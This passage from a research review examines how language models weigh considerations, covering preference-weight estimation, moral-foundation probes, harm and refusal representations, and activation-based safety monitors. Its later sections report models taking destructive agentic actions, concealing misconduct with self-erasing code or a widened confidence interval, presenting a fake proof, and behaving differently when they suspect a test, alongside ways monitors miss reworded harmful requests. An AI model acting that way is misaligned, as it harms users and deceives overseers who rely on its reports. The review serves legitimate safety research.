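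Llama 3.3 70B was one of the twelve models, and McKenzie and colleagues' probe reads its activations, so a researcher could run the probe on both versions of each medical scenario and compare the change in the probe's score with the change in the model's answers. Most of the rise in the score should come from the tokens that describe the possible harm. The researcher could then add the probe's vector at those tokens and, in a separate run, at the tokens that state the duty of confidentiality. This would show whether the vector gives more weight to whichever consideration it is added to, or makes the model disclose in both cases.

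## Decision weight: how far a consideration moves a choice

One way to measure considerations separately is by their decision weight, or how far each one moves a model's choices. Decision weight can differ from the importance in the model's activations and from the importance the model states:

| What the prompt says, and what the model does | Importance in the activations | Importance the model states | Decision weight |
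|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's father needs daily care, but the advice is the same if he only needs a lift once a year | High | High | None |
| The salary clears her debts; the model calls this a minor point but follows it | High | Low | High |
| The new job comes first in the list of options, and the model picks whatever comes first | Low | None | High |

Being first in a list is no reason to take a job, but it can still move a choice.

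### Estimating decision weights from choices

A single choice reveals little about how much each consideration mattered. If a model advises Maya to stay, her father's need may have narrowly outweighed the salary, or the salary may not have counted at all. Researchers therefore collect many choices between options that vary in several attributes. In marketing this is called conjoint analysis, and *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) describes its central idea as splitting an overall evaluation into a separate contribution from each attribute. Gilg and colleagues instead fitted a single utility to each whole option.

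Suppose Maya does move, and a model chooses between pairs of flats for her. The flats differ in natural light and in noise, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Let d₁ be how much lighter flat A is than flat B, d₂ how much noisier it is, and p the probability that the model chooses A. If light has a coefficient of 2 and noise has a coefficient of −1, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = 2·d₁ − 1·d₂

| Extra light in A (d₁) | Extra noise in A (d₂) | 2·d₁ − d₂ | Probability of choosing A |
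|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 27% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | −1 | 3 | 95% |

A researcher sees only the choices and has to estimate the coefficients from them. In the first row, log(0.88/0.12) is about 2, which is the coefficient for light. In the second, log(0.27/0.73) is about −1, which is the coefficient for noise. Logistic regression finds the coefficients that best fit all the choices together.

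The attributes have to vary independently. If every light flat were quiet and every dark flat noisy, the researcher would see only the combined effect of 3. Coefficients of 2 and −1 would fit no better than 3 and 0, or 0 and −3.

Researchers call these coefficients attribute weights, but they have signs, so they are signed values in this report's notation. Light has a direction of +1 and a weight of 2, and noise has a direction of −1 and a weight of 1.

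Only the ratio between the coefficients measures the model's priorities. Coefficients of 4 and −2 would describe a model that has the same priorities but chooses more consistently. The coefficients also depend on the range of each scale, because going from silence to a busy road matters more than going from silence to a humming fridge. The regression assumes that contributions add up, so it would need an extra term for cases like the run in heat and rain, where two drawbacks together count for less than either alone.

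### Models that report their own attribute weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, used this method to test whether models can report what drives their choices. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices by 100 fictional characters. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between condos. The researchers gave each character five attribute weights, picked at random between −100 and +100. The training data included the choices but not the weights, and the models could not guess the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

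The fine-tuned models then made 50 new choices for each character. The weights estimated from these choices had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked how heavily the model was weighting each attribute, and compared its reports with the estimates:

| Correlation with the weights the fine-tuned model used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
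|---|---|---|
| Reports from the base model, before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the last row, the models were trained on accurate reports for half of the characters and tested on the other half. This training also helped with preferences the models already had. For 100 new characters, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of in people is about 0.80.

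These figures say less about weight than they seem to, because both the reports and the estimates have signs. Imagine a model that knows only directions, and reports +100 for every attribute that counts in favour and −100 for every attribute that counts against. If the true values are spread evenly from −100 to +100, its reports have a correlation with them of

average size / standard deviation = 50 / 57.7 ≈ 0.87

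That is higher than any correlation in the table. A model that got the direction right 81% of the time but had no information about size would score 0.54, and at 93% it would score about 0.75. The models may well have had information about size too, but that can't be established from these correlations. Comparing the absolute values of both sets of numbers would test weight alone, and Plunkett and colleagues have released the data needed to do this.

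Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open Qwen3 models, whose internals they could examine. They needed only 16 decisions to estimate each character's five coefficients, because they used the model's probability of answering "A" and not just its answer. Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report the coefficients accurately. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up giving reports that were negatively correlated with their choices, which nobody has explained.

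With slightly different training settings, the largest model learned to choose long before it learned to report. After 1,000 training steps, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, even though the training never included a report. (Reports of direction alone could again score about this well.)

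The information about preferences had also moved. Atkinson and colleagues fine-tuned the model by adding small sets of extra parameters, called adapters, to each layer. When they removed the adapters layer by layer, the later version of the model lost its preferences five or six layers earlier than the first version did. They suspect that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for later layers to put it into words. In support of this, a 14-billion-parameter model reported its preferences badly when they trained all 40 layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

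They then tested whether choosing and reporting use the same parameters. On top of each version of the large model, they trained 32 small adapters, each for one new character, and estimated how much every component of an adapter contributed to each task. The two sets of contributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that didn't. Both tasks relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models. In the inaccurate ones, reporting still did, but choosing relied most on layer 49.

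The scores for the two groups overlap, so the method can't reliably classify an individual model. All the accurate models were built on the later version and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so some other difference between the versions may explain part of the gap in scores.

### From an accurate report to an internal quantity

If a model accurately reports preferences that researchers chose at random, its parameters must contain information about those preferences. That is a good reason to look for a matching quantity in the activations, but there may not be one when the model chooses. In the example of the flats, the activations might hold only the differences in light and noise, while the weights 2 and −1 are parameters of a later layer. That layer would output 2·d₁ − d₂, and no activation would contain the 2 by itself.

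The same model might retrieve the 2 in some other way when asked about it. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to choose may also have disposed it to state the right numbers without "looking inward". Atkinson and colleagues' result makes two unrelated copies of the number less likely, but it shows that choosing and reporting share parameters, not activations.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model's report can depend on its internal states without the model introspecting in the strong sense, which requires representing those states as its own. A model might store "Macbeth dislikes noise" just as it stores the capital of France, without ever examining how it decides. This objection matters little for research on weight, because a stored fact about how much Macbeth dislikes noise would still be worth probing, provided the model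 also uses it to choose.

Their experiments still give a reason for caution about models' reports on themselves. They told models that a researcher might inject a thought into their activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often detected real injections and rarely reported one in ordinary runs. But they also reported an injection when the prompt had only told them that they were obsessed with some topic. The models seem to have detected that something was unusual, rather than that someone had changed their activations. A model's statement that a consideration is important could likewise depend on cues in the prompt rather than on how much the consideration affects its choice.

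A model's reports can also miss information that the model has. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open models whether somebody had altered their computation, and none answered better than chance. One model gave the same answer every time, but its confidence in that answer distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.647. So even if a model can't report how much something matters to it, its activations may still contain that information.

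The fictional characters would suit a weight probe, though nobody seems to have tried one on them. Their attribute weights are random, so size and direction are independent, as a crossed design requires. A researcher could record the activations on the words "noise level" while the model chooses, train a probe to predict the size of that attribute's weight for 80 of the 100 characters, and test it on the other 20. The probe would fail if those activations held only signed value.

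### Moral foundations and dilemmas

The considerations in a moral dilemma are harder to vary than the attributes of a flat. Researchers have studied moral considerations using moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgements draw on several distinct concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six linear probes on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. Each probe separated sentences about one moral foundation from neutral sentences with a similar topic, length and structure. The six probe vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, so they share a component. Six probes for other properties, such as tense and sentiment, had an average similarity of 0.013, so training six probes this way doesn't always produce a shared component.

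This component might represent moral importance, but it might instead represent the presence of a moral topic, because every probe compared moral text with neutral text. It might also represent emotion, which Reblitz-Richardson names as the main possibility left to rule out. A test for importance would need moral sentences that range from trivial to grave.

Reblitz-Richardson then trained probes on 300 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. If the vector for care-authority dilemmas were just a mixture of the care and authority vectors, it would lie entirely in the plane containing them. On average, only 11.8% of a dilemma vector's squared length lay in the plane of its own two foundations, compared with 4.4% for the planes of unrelated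 foundations. Within the plane of its own foundations, the two contributed almost equally, with an average balance of 0.486, where 0.5 is even. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment".

Tension in this sense is not a pair of weights. If the nurse's patient had a mild headache, care should weigh less and the rules about as much as before. But each vector summarises all the dilemmas for its pair of foundations, so it can't show how the balance shifts from one dilemma to another. We would also expect an even balance if the vector recorded only that both topics are present, and not how much each one matters.

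The remaining 88% is not clear evidence of tension either. Reblitz-Richardson thinks that much of it reflects a difference in style, since the dilemmas were little stories and the examples of single foundations were plain statements. Some of it is probably noise, because each dilemma probe had 2,048 multipliers and only 16 pairs of training texts. In a larger OLMo model, vectors for the same foundation from two different datasets had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.21, so they shared less than 5% of their squared length. The 12% doesn't look low next to that, though that comparison used another method and even fewer texts.

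A direct test would vary the patient's pain from mild to agonising across several versions of one dilemma and keep the broken rule the same. If the model weighs care, the activation should move along the care vector as the pain gets worse, and the distance it moves should predict how often the model sides with the nurse. A second set should hold the pain fixed and vary how serious the breach is.

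Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, come closer to increasing or decreasing a moral foundation's influence. They computed vectors for five foundations in 14 models and steered with each vector while the model completed a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of the 70 model-foundation pairs, the score for that foundation rose or fell roughly in proportion to steering strength. They also steered four models with small groups of sparse-autoencoder features, which had a larger effect than the ordinary vectors in 17 of 20 comparisons.

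But a questionnaire measures the importance a model states, which can differ from decision weight. The steered models would also need to choose between options that vary independently in how much harm they prevent and how many rules they break. A researcher could then estimate the coefficients with and without steering. If the care vector changes the weight of care, the coefficient for harm prevention should grow while the coefficient for rule-breaking stays about the same.

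### Mixtures of ethical frameworks

A mixture of ethical theories looks more like a set of weights, because it includes an amount for each theory. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason about moral scenarios in four steps. Another model then divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks for each step. A step might get 40 points for duties, 30 for consequences, 20 for good character and 10 for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict this division from the activation at the end of the step.

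The error measure was KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted division matches the real one and grows as the two differ. The best probe for Llama, at layer 63 of 81, had 22.2% lower error than a baseline that always predicted the average division for that step. The best probe for Qwen, at layer 17, had 16.8% lower error than the baseline. So the activations contain information about the division, though much of the error remains.

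The points describe what the text draws on, not how far each consideration moves the choice. Consequences can get many points in a step that discusses them at length and then dismisses them. The points also have to add up to 100, so they don't show how much is at stake overall. A dilemma about a kidney and one about a parking space could both get 50 points for duties and 50 for consequences.

Steering at the best probe layers did not consistently increase control over the mixture of frameworks. Without steering, Qwen's judgements were 2.8 percentage points more accurate when its reasoning kept to one framework than when it switched, and steering widened this gap to 4.0 points. In Llama, steering removed a gap of 1.3 points. Huang and colleagues steered compressed copies of the models but took the unsteered figures from the full versions, so compression may explain some of these changes.

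They also estimated which layers would be best for reducing switches between frameworks. These were layer 6 for Llama and layer 1 for Qwen, far from the layers where the probes did best. But they calculated this by adding one fixed vector to saved activations, without running the rest of the model, so the estimate is weak evidence about where steering works.

### Weight as attention or readout

All these searches could fail if the activations on a consideration never contain its weight, and the weight exists only in how strongly later layers attend to the consideration or respond to it.

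When an attention layer updates a token, it takes an average of information from that token and earlier ones, and gives each of them a share of its attention. Suppose that the tokens for Maya's four considerations contain only a direction, +1 or −1, and that the final token attends to them in proportion to 9, 2, 2 and 9. The result is

0.41 + 0.09 − 0.09 − 0.41 = 0

which is a tie. If her sister's offer to live with their father reduces his 9 to a 4, the shares become 9/17, 2/17, 2/17 and 4/17. The result is then 0.29, which favours the job. The model has weighed the considerations correctly, although no token contains a 9 or a 4.

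To set the shares, the layer computes a key vector k from each earlier token's activation and a query vector q from the activation of the token it is updating. Each earlier token's share is proportional to e^(q · k). For the father's need to get 4.5 times as much attention as the clumsy software, its q · k has to be higher by ln 4.5, or about 1.5.

If q were the same in every decision, q · k would be a weighted sum of the numbers in the earlier token's activation, apart from some rescaling. A linear probe also computes a weighted sum, so it could recover the consideration's weight (on a logarithmic scale) from the consideration's own tokens. Attention is therefore an alternative to stored weight only when q changes with the decision. For example, the swimming pool might get a small share of attention when Maya is choosing a job and a large share when she is choosing where to train for a triathlon.

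The other possibility is readout, in which every consideration gets the same attention but later parameters multiply its effect, as the 2 and the −1 do in the example of the flats.

How much attention a token gets does not measure its effect on the output. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, recorded attention while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct replied to 200 messages about emotional experiences. Emotion-related tokens received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the other tokens in the same message. Yet the emotion often did not carry over into the reply. The average cosine similarity to the vector for the user's emotion fell from 0.239 in the message to 0.125 in the reply, and it fell in 77% of cases. Similarity fell most for anger and fury, but rose for gratitude.

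This may not be a case of high attention and low influence, although it looks like one. As Bollepally and colleagues point out, a calm reply to a furious person can be the right reply, and the fury may have led the model to choose it. The system prompt also included an instruction to rate how emotional the user's situation was, which could explain the extra attention. The comparison tokens would have included words like "the" and "my", which may get little attention in any task.

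Bollepally and colleagues treat attention as a measure of where processing goes, not of what causes the output. To test whether attention sets decision weight, researchers would have to change how much attention the model gives one consideration and check whether its choice changes.

### An experiment to locate weight

Word order can help separate stored weight from weight in processing. In models like these, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. Suppose the prompt states that Maya's father needs care every day, and a later sentence adds that her sister will move in with him. The activations on the first sentence are the same whether or not the second one follows. If the second sentence changes the advice, the model must have made that adjustment on later tokens.

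When the sister's offer comes first, the model could instead store a reduced weight on the tokens about the father. A researcher could test this by comparing this prompt with one in which the sister moves in with a friend. They could copy from the first run into the second either the activations on the tokens about the father, at every layer, or the attention from later tokens to those tokens, leaving the activations there unchanged.

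After each kind of copying, the researcher would estimate the decision weight of the father's need from many prompts, varying the salary and how often he needs care. A fall in this weight would show that the copied part carries the sister's effect:

| Copying the activations | Copying the attention | Where the weight is |
|---|---|---|
| Weight falls | No change | Stored with the consideration, in the information that later tokens take from it |
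| Weight falls | Weight falls | Stored with the consideration, where it determines how much attention the consideration gets |
| No change | Weight falls | Set by later tokens, through attention |
| No change | No change | Applied on later tokens, after they have read the consideration |

A real model may do several of these at once, and the size of each fall would then indicate how much each one contributes. The researcher should also run the test on good news, for example by adding that an aunt has already offered to pay off Maya's debts, which makes the salary matter less. Without this second test, the researcher couldn't rule out that the copied activations only make her father's situation less sad.

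The last row of the table leaves open whether a model collects weight at the punctuation after a clause, as small models do with sentiment, or at the final question. Copying the activations at those tokens, one position at a time, would show whether the weight is stored there or exists only as a multiplier in the model's parameters.

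## Monitoring how a model weighs safety

A firm asks an AI agent to free up space on a server. The agent deletes a large folder accompanied by a note that the folder holds the only copy of the clients' medical records. The log records the deletion but not the reason. The agent may have missed the note, read it and treated it as unimportant, or treated it as important and deleted the folder anyway.

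A monitor for weight would read the agent's activations to tell these cases apart. Its readings would have to support three claims: that the agent noticed the consideration, how much the agent took it to matter, and whether that affected what the agent did. Each failure needs a different remedy:

| Noticed the note | Importance in the activations | Decision weight | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | None | Put the note where the agent will read it |
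| Yes | Low | Low | Teach the agent that losing records is serious |
| Yes | High | Low | Train the agent to act on what it already represents |

The third claim is the hardest to support from a single run. If the agent kept the folder only because it lacked permission to delete it, the note had no decision weight, even though nothing went wrong. The firm would have to rerun the agent without the note and see whether it acts differently.

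Such a monitor depends on four conditions. The model must represent weight in its activations. The monitor must match each reading to the correct consideration. What the monitor reads must affect the model's decisions. And the readings must stay accurate on new kinds of text and after further training.

The first premise is still open because nobody has published a fully crossed test. Research on harmful requests comes closest to testing the other three, since it compares how harmful a request is according to the model's activations with whether the model refuses. But harm always counts against helping, so this research can't separate the weight of harm from its signed value.

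### Detecting harm and refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared harmful and harmless requests, including harmful ones that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which ends with the fixed markers that tell the model to begin its reply.

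When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request were closer to those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they were closer to those for other requests it answered. Similarly, when the model refused a harmless request, its activations were closer to those for other harmless requests at the end of the request, and to those for other refused requests at the end of the prompt. The earlier activations therefore seem to reflect whether a request is harmful, and the later ones whether the model is about to refuse.

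Subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, both taken at the end of the request, gives a harm vector. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, but so did adding a refusal vector. To distinguish the two vectors' effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each harmless request that told the model to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. The harm vector changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while the refusal vector usually left it at "No".

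The first result is strong evidence that the harm vector does more than trigger refusals, because a vector that only triggered refusals would be unlikely to make a model say "Certainly". The second result is less clear. In the comments on a post about the paper, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of its authors agrees that "refusal" in this test meant answering "No". The refusal vector may have made that word more likely however the model judged the request. Reversing the two answers would show whether the vector leaves the model's judgement unchanged or just makes it say "No".

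### Registering harm early and refusing late

Several papers from 2026 place harm recognition and refusal at different depths. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model with 19 layers. Harm became readable in the middle of the network, while the difference between refusing and complying kept increasing until the last layer. The harm and refusal vectors were almost at right angles throughout, with cosine similarities no larger than 0.10. *HARC* (2026) likewise found that the two vectors diverged most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

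Harm can still affect whether the model refuses when the two vectors are at right angles. Kompella and Mahajan added the harm vector at every step of Sarvam's replies to harmful requests it had previously answered. Sarvam then refused 65% of them, compared with about 13% with a random vector. It refused only 4% of harmless requests. Adding the vector in a single step had no lasting effect, because its influence faded within a few layers. The model apparently uses its representation of harm repeatedly as it writes.

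The gap between 65% and 4% could arise even if the vector added the same amount to every request, because harmful requests may have started closer to the point at which the model refuses, so more of them would have passed it. The gap therefore doesn't by itself show that the vector multiplied the weight of whatever harm was present.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) found a similar order in 18 pairs of a base model and the chat model its developers trained from it. Harm was easier to read from attention output than from MLP output, especially in early layers. When a request was harmful, the chat models' MLPs raised the scores of refusal words more than attention did.

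Chat training strengthened this push towards refusal in all 18 pairs of base and chat models. It also shifted the push to later layers. In the median model, the last quarter of the layers contributed 23% of the MLPs' push before chat training and 64% after. The training did not consistently make harm easier to read, so it seems to have raised the weight of harm in the decision without making the models better at detecting it.

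Weng and colleagues also examined six reasoning models. Harm remained detectable while these models reasoned, but the strong push towards refusal came only when they began to answer. A monitor could therefore detect harm well before there was any sign of whether that harm would change the reply.

Refusal may depend on only a small part of what a model represents about right and wrong. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) copied progressively larger parts of the moral content from one request to a matched one in OLMo-3-7B. The model's moral judgements shifted more with each larger part, but its refusals responded no more to the larger parts than to a single harm vector. If that is right, a betrayal could strongly affect whether OLMo judges an act to be wrong and hardly affect whether it helps with the act. Anyone monitoring the model would have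 to specify whether a reading concerns its moral judgements or its refusals. The pattern isn't universal, since Llama's refusals drew on broader moral content.

Reblitz-Richardson also gives a reason to be cautious about interpreting perpendicular vectors. In all four models he studied, activations at the last token before the reply varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. Moral content was hard to decode at that token, but the refusal decision was present only there. For that reason alone, vectors for moral content and refusal could easily look unrelated.

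Recognising harm is also a different ability from writing harmful text. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), removing certain parameters sharply reduced a model's ability to write harmful text but left its ability to detect and explain harm largely intact.

It is less clear how models represent the decision to refuse. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, July 2026) reports that a linear probe could predict whether Qwen models would refuse, with a score of about 0.85 where chance is 0.5. Kwon also searched for a single vector using matched requests, but none scored above 0.73 and none changed the decision when added. Kwon concludes that the decision is spread over several dimensions in these models, although another small model, SmolLM2, was an exception. But a linear probe also uses a single vector of weights, so its higher score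 might only mean that the search missed a better vector.

Two later papers suggest that the answer depends on the kind of refusal and the method. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that one vector is enough to steer refusals that come from safety training, and that several different vectors work about equally well. Even five dimensions were not enough to capture refusals in general contexts. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) attributes steering failures to where in the network researchers estimate the vector, rather than where they add it.

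### When a model answers a harmful request

A model that answers a harmful request may have registered little harm, or it may have registered the harm but given it little weight in its decision. Weng and colleagues found both. In some cases, the signs of harm and the push towards refusal were both weak. In others, the signs of harm were easier to detect, but the push towards refusal was still weaker than for requests the models correctly refused.

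Anthropic reports something similar in a much more capable model, Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes takes destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's analyses of the model's internals indicate that it is aware these actions are transgressive while it takes them. This is evidence that the model notices the transgression, but not evidence of how much the transgression matters to it.

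A model may seem to comply with a harmful request without giving harmful help. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) labelled replies as refusals if they contained certain phrases, as researchers often do. An audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that this method counted as answers found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial, sanitised or refusals in different words. Even when a model does give harmful help, the harm may still have had decision weight, since it could have raised the chance of a refusal from 5% to 40%.

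In the deleted-folder example, the monitor also needs a reading of importance that doesn't just follow the model's decision. If the reading falls whenever the model is about to go ahead, the monitor can't detect the third failure in the table, where importance is high but decision weight is low.

Mishra and colleagues devised a test for this. They took pairs of models, A and B, and kept only the requests that one refused and the other answered. They then calculated

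Π = (AUROC of A's reading for A's refusals) + (AUROC of B's reading for B's refusals) − 1

Suppose both readings depend only on the request and rank the requests in the same order. If A's reading has an AUROC of 0.7 for A's refusals, B's reading must have an AUROC of 0.3 for B's refusals, because B answered everything that A refused. Π is then zero. If each reading instead follows its own model's decisions, both AUROCs might be 0.7, and Π would be 0.4.

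They applied this test to Latent Guard, Zhao and colleagues' harm monitor, in 15 models. At the end of the request, Π was 0.04, so the reading was largely independent of each model's decision. At the end of the prompt, Π was 0.23. This difference supports Zhao and colleagues' claim that the two places carry different information. For comparison, the probability that a model would begin with a refusal word gave a Π of 0.45.

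The independent reading was not very good at detecting harm in new wording, however. Mishra and colleagues set each monitor to flag as many harmless requests as the model itself refused, and tested it on reworded requests:

| What flags the request | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 23% |
| Latent Guard, end of the prompt | 44% |

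A classifier that only counted words caught 24%. With more training examples, probes at the end of the request roughly matched the models' refusals. Of the 38 ways of reading activations, all those that clearly caught more than the refusals also tracked the model's decision.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found the same weakness by rewording 647 harmful requests without changing their intent. For the wording that Gemma-4-31B answered most often, three monitors that read its activations caught 66% to 71% of the requests it refused but only 21% to 24% of those it answered. When Gemma refused a request in its bluntest wording but answered it in another, its harm reading was on average 3.8 standard deviations lower for the wording it answered. In many of these cases, Gemma seems to have answered because it didn't register the harm, not because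 it gave the harm less weight.

Varied training data may help. Karne trained a text-reading monitor on several wordings of each request, both harmful and harmless, and its detection rate for requests that Gemma answered rose from 24% to 89%.

### How many alerts would be right

Even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of low-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones. Suppose a company runs it on a million interactions, of which 1% are high-stakes. The probe catches 43% of 10,000, or 4,300. It also flags 1% of the other 990,000, or 9,900. The share of its alerts that are right is

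4,300 / (4,300 + 9,900) ≈ 30%

and it misses 5,700 high-stakes interactions. The result depends heavily on how common high stakes are:

| Share that is high-stakes | Correct alerts | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43,000 | 9,000 | 83% |
| 1% | 4,300 | 9,900 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 430 | 9,990 | 4% |

These alerts could still serve as the first filter that McKenzie and colleagues intended. But the company wants to find cases where the model gives safety too little weight, and high stakes alone don't show that. If the model did this in 1 in 100 of the high-stakes interactions, there would be 100 such cases in the million. The probe would flag about 43 of them, so about 0.3% of its alerts would be for these cases. That percentage would be even lower if the probe, like Karne's monitors, was worst at detecting cases where the model goes wrong.

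Adding more monitors may not solve this. Karne combined seven monitors while keeping the overall false-positive rate at 1%, and the combination missed more of the requests that Gemma answered than the best single monitor did. The monitors tended to miss the same requests.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview shows why monitoring requires knowing what a reading is about. Anthropic applied Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion vectors to episodes in which the model misbehaved. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) points out an apparent conflict between two of the findings.

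The first concerns destructive actions that the model took while working as an agent. Steering with positive emotion vectors made these actions more common, and steering with negative ones made them less common. Anthropic interprets this to mean that negative emotion makes the model stop and think. Vectors for personality traits such as perfectionism also reduced destructive actions.

The second finding concerns tasks the model kept failing. The vector for "desperate" became more active as the failures continued and less active once the model found a shortcut, even an illegitimate one. In one episode, the model tried to prove something unprovable. The vector's activity rose during the model's honest attempts and fell when the model settled on a trivial trick. Vectors for hope and satisfaction then became more active as it presented an incorrect proof. Negative emotion therefore seems to lead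 to misbehaviour here, although it seemed to prevent it in the first finding.

The two findings rest on different kinds of evidence. The first comes partly from steering, while the second describes the order of events, and desperation could rise and fall without causing the shortcut. But Peiris notes that Sofroniew and colleagues had found that steering an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the "desperate" vector made it cheat more, so the conflict is probably not due only to the difference in method.

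Peiris suggests that the vectors may track situations rather than emotions. An agent that is running out of options is in what people would call a desperate situation, and finding any way forward changes that situation. On this view, the emotion vectors pick up only the part of the situation that emotional language describes. As evidence, Peiris notes that when Sonnet 4.5 cheated under "desperate" steering, its writing showed no sign of desperation. But Berg and Kaiser's experiments suggest that steering can change a model's choices without changing its words, so this isn't strong evidence against an emotional explanation.

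The conflict may also disappear if we account for which consideration the negative emotion is attached to. If deleting a folder seems bad, that counts against deleting it, but if failing at a task seems bad, that counts in favour of anything that ends the failure, including a fake proof. The same amount of negative emotion can therefore favour opposite actions, so a monitor that measures only the total would predict the model's action poorly. We could test this explanation by steering with a negative vector on only the tokens that describe the folder, and then on only the tokens that describe the unfinished task.

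Emotion vectors may also miss some misconduct. In two other episodes, the model covered up what it had done, once by using code that erased itself and once by widening a confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic studied these episodes with sparse-autoencoder features, such as ones for concealment and strategic manipulation, and with a tool that describes activations in words. The system card gives no emotion readings for either episode, and Peiris proposes taking them. If the readings were flat while the concealment features were strongly active, an emotion monitor would have missed the cover-up.

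### Monitors in use

Companies already use probes on activations as safety monitors. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team is giving such work more attention. Developers currently catch many problems by reading what a model writes while it reasons, but this may become less reliable as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

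The team long aimed to explain completely how a neural network works, but this has proved difficult. It now concentrates on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text look promising, and Anthropic runs monitors based on them in production. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

A translation could help with the second premise because it can name a consideration, whereas a probe gives only a number. For the deleted folder, the translation might be "the agent knew the records were irreplaceable." But that sentence doesn't measure how much weight the agent gave this, and the translator could add the word "irreplaceable" because it fits the story. Researchers could test translators on crossed designs, as they would probes.

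### Scenarios that look like tests

High-stakes choices are rare in ordinary conversations but common in safety tests, so a model might treat a high-stakes scenario as a test. This would make both the monitor's reading and the model's behaviour harder to interpret. For example, an agent may delete medical records because it believes they are fake, or act more carefully than usual because it thinks someone is watching.

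Models seem to distinguish tests from real use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, computed a vector from pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The vector separated real conversations from benchmark questions in all six open models they studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of evaluation awareness, and the vector barely predicted which replies did. Adding the vector made such signs more common in the models the researchers steered.

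The benchmarks were school mathematics, questions about common misconceptions and tests of honesty, so the vector may have partly detected the style of benchmark questions. None of this shows whether gravity by itself makes a prompt look like a test. But models' recognition of tests already affects safety work. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model often said it was being tested.

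An experimenter could vary the contents of the folder and the signs of a test separately. The table shows what three different probes should read:

| Folder contents | Client names | Importance as described | Looks like a test | Importance if the model discounts tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | Ordinary | High | Low | High |
| Medical records | "Test User 1" | High | High | Low |
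| Old lunch menus | Ordinary | Low | Low | Low |
| Old lunch menus | "Test User 1" | Low | High | Low |

If the model gives the folder less weight because it thinks the scenario is a test, a low reading on the second row would correctly measure how much it thinks the folder matters, but would poorly predict how it would treat real records. Steering the model towards treating the scenario as real and checking whether the reading rises would help to identify such cases.

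### Further training

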